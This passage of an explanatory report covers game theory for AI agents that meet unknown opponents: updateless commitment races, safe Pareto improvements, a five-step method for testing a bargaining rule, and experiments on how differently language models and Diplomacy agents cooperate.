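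DiGiovanni doubts another objection, that people's behavior seems to fit equilibrium models, because people often depart from equilibrium even in games with far fewer strategies than these bargainers have. DiGiovanni instead adopts Stalnaker's view of games and proposes studying which beliefs the agents are likely to hold and why.

### The race to decide first

Abram Demski makes a similar criticism of updateless decision theory in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy before seeing any evidence, which gives it an advantage against an opponent that observes the policy and responds to it. At the bridge, for example, the agent can commit to going, and the opponent's best response is then to wait.

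Two updateless agents cannot both have this advantage. Demski compares their position to that of players who write their strategies on slips of paper without peeking. Each wants its own commitments in place before the other decides, which results in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy that covers every possible opponent is also harder to work out than a single action, and an agent racing to commit first has less time to work it out.

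An updateless agent can coordinate with itself because its later choices all follow from one prior. But different agents may start from different priors, and an agent that refuses to look at evidence can't find out what the others' priors are. Demski suspects that agents need to learn which equilibrium they are in. However, learning about each other is like playing a repeated game, which can have many equilibria, including very bad ones. Demski presents this argument as an intuition and doesn't claim to prove it.

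A commenter objected that opponents can't exploit an updateless agent that thinks longer. Suppose a clever driver makes itself reckless because it expects the agent to give way. The agent can adopt a policy of crashing into such drivers, and a driver who foresees this has no reason to become reckless. Another commenter replied that the agent would have to avoid acting on what it had proved about the driver. Nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general.

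The first commenter then proposed a program that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. The second pointed out that a person could beat it by driving straight, since the program would predict this and swerve. The first agreed that the program would lose to a person who trusted its proofs.

*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a forum post, describes the race as a hierarchy. At the lowest level, a player simply acts. One level up, it reacts to the opponent's action, and above that, it plans around the opponent's reactions. A player one level above its opponent can win the bridge game by visibly committing to go. If two identical players both try this, they will crash. If each instead tries to work out the other's level and aim one higher, their calculations never end.

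Demski tentatively suggests building agents that learn when to act as an updateless agent would, instead of fixing everything from an initial prior. Demski is unsure whether this would help different agents coordinate.

### How much similarity settles

Reasoning from similarity works best for exact copies. If two copies have the same information and make no random choices, they must do the same thing. An agent that knows this needs to compare only the outcomes in which both players act alike. It therefore chooses stag in the stag hunt, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma (3 versus 1), and waits at the bridge (6 versus 0).

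The same similarity is harmful when the players need to act differently. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a deterministic algorithm with the same prompt always succeed when the game rewards matching actions and always fail when it rewards different ones.

For agents that are merely similar, the answer depends on how similar they are. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating is better only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is better only if s is above 75%.

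To conclude that s is high, the agent needs a reason to think that the other player's choice would vary with its own, such as knowing that they run the same code on the same input. A record of past agreement is not enough. Two programs that always defect agree in every game, but this is no evidence that one would cooperate if the other did.

Using the same decision theory is a much weaker connection. DiGiovanni defines an agent's decision procedure as the whole process from its evidence to its choice of program. Two agents can accept the same theory but represent the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations. Even if they do all of this the same way, they may have seen different facts.

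DiGiovanni thinks rational agents are more likely to fall into several clusters than to all reason alike, and that they can accurately predict each other by introspection only within a cluster. An agent that predicts by introspection assumes that the considerations that strike it will also strike the other agent. To use this reasoning on a stranger, it therefore needs evidence that the stranger belongs to its own cluster.

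### Improving every outcome without choosing one

Players who disagree about which equilibrium to expect may still be able to agree on a change that leaves both better off in any case. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea, called a safe Pareto improvement, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In their opening example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert and will go to war if both insist on annexing it.

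Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a small example based on another version of chicken.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The column player also has a third action, concede, which gives the row player 8 and the column player 0. Swerving always gives the column player more than conceding, so we can assume it would never choose to concede.

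A coin toss over who gets to dare would give each player an average of 3. A player who is confident of getting 5 would refuse this, and so would one who merely wants to appear confident. The safe improvement avoids the dispute. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and a binding agreement determines what happens next:

- If one wrote "dare" and the other "swerve", the column player concedes. The players then divide the 8 points so that the one who wrote "dare" has 5 and the other has 3.
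- If both wrote "swerve", the column player concedes and they split the 8 points equally.
- If both wrote "dare", they both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

The written choices therefore have these payoffs:

| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every outcome in the new game is at least as good for both players as the corresponding outcome in the original, and better for at least one. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In both games, a player who thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve does better by daring.

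This is why the agreement does not simply replace the crash with 4 points each. If it did, writing "dare" would be the better choice whatever the other player wrote, so both would write it and get 4. A player who would have got 5 in the original game would be worse off.

The players do not have to predict which equilibrium they would have reached, but three assumptions must hold. The players can make binding agreements and transfer payoffs, they never choose dominated actions, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of actions and the scale of payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states a formal version of the last assumption. It is plausible for players who care only about payoffs, but it could fail if players find choosing "dare" on paper less frightening than risking a real collision.

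Some games have no improvement of this kind. The bridge game has none, even if the drivers can pay each other. Both waiting gives a total of 12, the highest available, so any improvement has to leave those payoffs at 6 each. Each driver's other possible payoffs are 7 and some amounts below 6. Stretching the scale around 6 would lower the payoffs below 6, and compressing it would lower the 7.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside investor can. The drivers agree that they will both wait, whatever they write, and will use payments to give each other the payoffs that their written choices would have earned. They pay the investor whatever is left of the 12 points, which is 12 if both wrote "go", 3 if only one did and nothing if both wrote "wait". The investor buys this claim in advance, and the drivers split the price.

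An investor who expects the mixed equilibrium would value the claim at 2.67. At that price, each driver's expected payoff rises from 4.67 to 6. Only the investor has to assign probabilities to what the drivers will write. The sale must not influence the drivers' choices, so they make no other commitments beforehand and don't learn the price until they have chosen.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each player adds a renegotiation step to a default program. If the defaults would produce an inefficient outcome, such as a crash, and the renegotiation steps are compatible, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

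This resembles Bob's program that backs down when demands conflict, but DiGiovanni points out that a renegotiating program departs from its default only if the other program makes the same demands it would have made against the default alone. If Alice's program demands more because Bob's can renegotiate, it loses the chance to renegotiate and faces his default. She therefore can't exploit his willingness to avoid a crash as she could before.

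A game often has many safe improvements, so the players still have to bargain over which one to adopt. In the paper version of chicken, for instance, they could choose a smaller improvement that favors one of them. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements available much more often but tended to make this bargaining harder. If the players can't agree, they are left with the original game.

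## Testing a decision rule for an AI that will meet unknown AIs

An AI that has no agreement with its opponent must rely on the decision rule its developer gave it. The developer can check much of that rule on paper. But the opponent assumption is a claim about other agents, and only evidence about them can support it. A developer can judge a finished rule in five steps:

1. Write down the game, including what each player can observe before choosing.
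2. State the opponent assumption.
3. Compute the rule's answer.
4. Check that the answer exists, is unique and changes little when the payoffs or the opponent assumption change slightly.
5. Play the rule against opponents it was not designed for.

### Two agents dividing 10

Suppose two companies' purchasing agents have saved 10 by ordering together and must divide the money. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

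| Agent's demand | Other demands 4 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each demand is the best response to one of the other agent's demands, so none is dominated. In the equilibria where neither agent randomizes, either both demand 5 or one demands 4 and the other 6. Every demand is therefore part of some equilibrium, so instructing the agent to play its part in an equilibrium does not exclude any demand.

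Maximin gives a definite answer, 4, the only demand that never earns 0. Minimax regret also gives 4 if the agent cannot randomize, because the largest possible regret is 2 for a demand of 4, 4 for a demand of 5, and 5 for a demand of 6. An agent that can randomize can lower its maximum expected regret. If it demands 4 about 63% of the time, 5 20% of the time and 6 about 17% of the time, its expected regret is 1.47 whatever the other agent does.

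An expected-value rule needs the probability p that the other agent will demand 6. A demand of 4 always earns 4, and a demand of 5 earns 5(1 − p) on average, so 5 is better than 4 exactly when p is below 1/5. (Demanding 6 is never the best choice unless the chance of facing a 4 is above 2/3. Assume here that it is lower.)

This rule always has an answer, and the answer is unique unless p is exactly 1/5. However, the rule is unstable near that value. A demand of 5 is worth 4.1 if p is 18% and 3.9 if p is 22%, a difference of two agents in a sample of 50 past opponents. A developer would need about 1,500 independent observations to estimate a probability near 20% to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

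As in the stag hunt, a mistake this close to the threshold lowers the payoff only slightly, here by 0.1 on average. But if half of all opponents demand 6, an agent that demands 5 averages 2.5 instead of the 4 it would get by demanding 4.

The developer should also vary the description of the game. If the saving is 9.9 instead of 10, two agents that each demand 5 get nothing, and a demand of 4 no longer succeeds against a 6. If the other agent could demand 7, every demand would guarantee 0, so maximin would rank them equally. Minimax regret would still select 4, because none of the agent's demands earns anything against a 7.

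### A table of results

In the last step, the developer can record each rule's average payoff against several kinds of opponent in a table. The final column is for an opponent that knows the rule and plays a best response to it.

| Rule | Always demands 4 | Always demands 5 | Always demands 6 | Copy of the rule | Best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Demand 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
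| Demand 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Minimax regret with randomizing | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Demanding 5 looks excellent except for the 0 in the third column. A developer who tested it only against copies and best responders would not see that 0 or learn that the rule depends on p.

An overall average can hide the same problem. In a test with ten opponents, one of which always demands 6 while the others demand 4 or 5, the rule of demanding 5 averages 4.5. If three of the ten demand 6, the same rule averages 3.5 and ranks below the rule of demanding 4. Choosing the test opponents therefore has the same effect as choosing a prior, so the developer should publish the whole table and not just the average.

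### Why success against copies is not enough

The board game Diplomacy shows what an AI can miss if it learns only by self-play. Seven players compete for control of Europe and give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. An attack often needs help from another player's unit, and the two players' orders must match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send each other messages.

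Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. The results were very different in the seven-player game, where equally good players would score 14.3% each. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier agent that learned from human games.

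| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | Copies of DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Copies of DORA from another training run | 3.2% to 7.5% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | Copies of SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | Copies of DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably led to an equilibrium unlike the one people play. A second run of the same training method seems to have reached a different equilibrium from the first. An agent that expects help in one place won't get it if the other players' convention is to offer help somewhere else.

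This does not happen in two-player zero-sum games, where any optimal strategy works against any other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) adds that in games involving cooperation, self-play does not guarantee good results with people, even with unlimited computing power. For example, agents that invent a language by talking to each other would almost certainly not invent English.

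DORA had a weakness in the two-player game as well. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, and that program won 90.5% of its games against DORA. DORA was better than the best human players but still far from a minimax strategy, and matches against people had not revealed this.

A rule can also do well with others and badly with a copy of itself. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which random errors sometimes reverse a player's move. Their agent estimates whether each defection was deliberate. If errors occur at rate ε, an agent that looks one round ahead will blame a defection on error only if it had put the chance of cooperation above 1 − ε, which is 90% when the error rate is 10%.

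Against tit-for-tat, the agent did better than a similar one that made no allowance for errors. Two copies of it also cooperated well when errors were rare, but their cooperation collapsed when the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. After a few errors, one copy concludes that the other has turned hostile and retaliates. The other now has real evidence of hostility, and soon both expect defection. This cannot happen with tit-for-tat, which forms no beliefs about its partner.

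### How much AI opponents differ

A few test opponents would be enough if AIs all behaved alike. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, which were more advanced, played only the fixed strategies. The models made 826,990 decisions in total.

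The models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions and in games where the main task was to coordinate. This is consistent with the matching experiment described earlier, in which different models often chose the same answer. But in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Those two figures are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5 Nano played against other models and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. However, the models also responded very differently to the same move by an opponent.

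| Model | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated | Cooperation after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro look similar here, but they differed in the tenth round, which both knew was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro always defected. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed this difference.

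Knowing which company built an opponent helps only a little, because behavior changed between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. There is less evidence on individual advanced models, since each played only once under each condition.

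Affonso also included games about dividing a sum. When the models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total, and had little to do with how often they cooperated in other games. The purchasing agent can't choose its demand from these averages alone, because the best choice depends on how opponents' demands are distributed. Suppose opponents demand an average of 4.8 out of 10. If 20% of them demand 4 and 80% demand 5, the agent should demand 5. If 50% demand 4, 20% demand 5 and 30% demand 6, the average is the same but the agent should demand 4.

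Users' instructions are another source of variation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for group games and turn them into code. They prompted the models to take either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. The models wrote 9,216 strategies.

In one game, each player can keep a point or contribute it to a pool that doubles in value and is then shared equally. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy on all 5,461 histories that its three opponents could produce in a seven-round game. The table shows how often, on average, the strategies contributed.

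| Model | Collective strategies | Selfish strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The instruction made more difference than the model, but the models also produced different strategies from the same instruction. Gemini's typical collective strategy contributed only if all three other players had just contributed. For the other two models, one other contributor was usually enough.

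Small differences in a group's makeup could also have large effects. With strategies written by Claude or GPT, the group's total payoff dropped sharply when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. An agent that depends on others' contributions therefore faces a threshold, much like the purchasing agent's 1/5.

Agents can differ even when they use the same model. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, a 2026 study of bargaining agents, drew on a contest in which 34 teams built agents using two versions of Gemini 2.5. The agents differed mainly in the code and prompts around the model. The study tested its predictions on 91 of these agents, which had made 11,341 decisions to accept or reject an offer.

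Even this large collection would not settle a question like the purchasing agent's. If all 91 agents were independent, an estimate near 20% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. But some are successive versions from the same team. If each team's versions behaved alike, there would be only 34 independent agents, and the margin would be about 13 points. Collecting more decisions from the same agents would not reduce the margin much.

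### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Research on ad hoc teamwork deals with agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met, without prior arrangement. The team members share a single reward, so they have no conflict of interest. Researchers train an agent with one set of teammates and then measure its average reward with another.

Low rewards may be the fault of a weak teammate, so researchers often divide the agent's reward by the reward that the best possible partner would have earned with that teammate. For agent π and teammate τ, the score is

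J(π, τ) / max over π′ of J(π′, τ)

where J is the team's expected reward. The choice of score can affect which rule wins. If we apply this one to the division game, demanding 5 scores 5/6 against a 4, 1 against a 5 and 0 against a 6. Demanding 4 scores 2/3, 4/5 and 1. If 4s and 5s are equally common, demanding 5 has the higher average only when fewer than 15.5% of opponents demand 6. The threshold for actual payoffs is 20%, so the developer should not use this score to choose a demand.

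*JaxAHT* (2026) compares training methods in this way on a foraging task, the cooking game Overcooked and a small version of the card game Hanabi. The researchers tuned each method on a third set of teammates, separate from those used to evaluate it. No method was best on every task. Explicitly modeling the teammate helped in Overcooked, where partners take on different roles, but made results worse in Hanabi.

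Some agents also earned more than the estimated best possible partner. The researchers had made that estimate by training an agent with one teammate at a time, but agents trained with many teammates sometimes learned to do better. Comparing a rule with an estimated best response can therefore make the rule look better than it is.

An agent may fail because its partner is new or because the task is new. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) distinguishes these causes by testing agents separately with unfamiliar partners and in unfamiliar kitchen layouts.

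Contests have extended such tests to players with partly conflicting interests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for situations such as haggling, organizing a strike and agreeing on a pub. The final evaluation used scenarios and partners that the teams had not seen.

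Each agent played both as a "resident", in a group made up mostly of its own copies, and as a "visitor", in the minority, where it had to adapt to what the others were doing. The Diplomacy experiments used a similar comparison, and DORA's trouble appeared when it was the visitor.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest shows little about what stronger models could do or how well different models would cooperate.

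In many other contests, the opponents are the other entrants. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, for instance, all the entrants play each other. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) reports that the organizers also ran a pilot in which people took part in 1,456 negotiations with agents. This widens the range of opponents, although the people were conference attendees competing for a prize and may not negotiate like ordinary customers.

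Changing the market can matter as much as changing the opponents. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market with nine types of negotiating program on each side. Carriers and shippers agreed on prices in separate negotiations, and a matching procedure then decided which agreements went ahead, so a carrier could make a deal and still lose the job to a rival.

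One program had learned only from isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it won a job 62% of the time in a balanced market, 84% when carriers were scarce, and only 16% when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them.

That collapse was less severe than it looks. The program's average margin fell from $90 to $41, which still ranked fifth of the nine carriers. The simplest program won a job 94% of the time but lost $62 on average, because it accepted prices that were too low. The developer should therefore measure what the user cares about, which here is profit.

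### Opponents that react to the rule

In the division game, the table of results covers everything an opponent can do, because there are only three possible demands. Longer games have far too many strategies to test them all. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy that responds to the opponent's moves needs an instruction for each of the 1,023 possible histories of those moves. With two choices for each history, there are 2¹⁰²³ such strategies that don't randomize. A developer can try only a tiny sample of them, drawn from agents that exist today.

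Opponents may also treat the AI differently depending on what they know about it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. They cooperated in 84% when they could chat with it once before the game, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating, with or without chat, so its opening move does not explain the difference. A developer who tested it only without chat would have badly underestimated how cooperative its partners could be.

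People also seemed to use different strategies with an AI than with another person. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those with a human partner played tit-for-tat, but almost none with an AI partner did. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate unconditionally. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on chat, because players cooperated so often that there were few chances to see how they would respond to a defection. The two groups also took part at different universities.

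A successful rule can change the population it meets. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of users who were earning more. In groups of four, the collective attitude remained fairly common in two of the three games. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three, and the groups ended up with 4% to 23% of the possible gains. The simulation leaves out communication and reputation, which might have prevented this, but it shows how a test against the initial population can become outdated.

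The same thing can happen in the division game. Suppose that most purchasing agents follow maximin and demand 4. An agent that demands 6 then earns more than they do as long as over two thirds of its opponents demand 4. If developers copy whatever earns the most, demands of 6 will spread until they make up a third of all demands. At that point, demands of 4 and 6 both earn 4 on average, and an agent that demands 5 earns only 3.33. A test run before maximin became popular might have found hardly any agents demanding 6.
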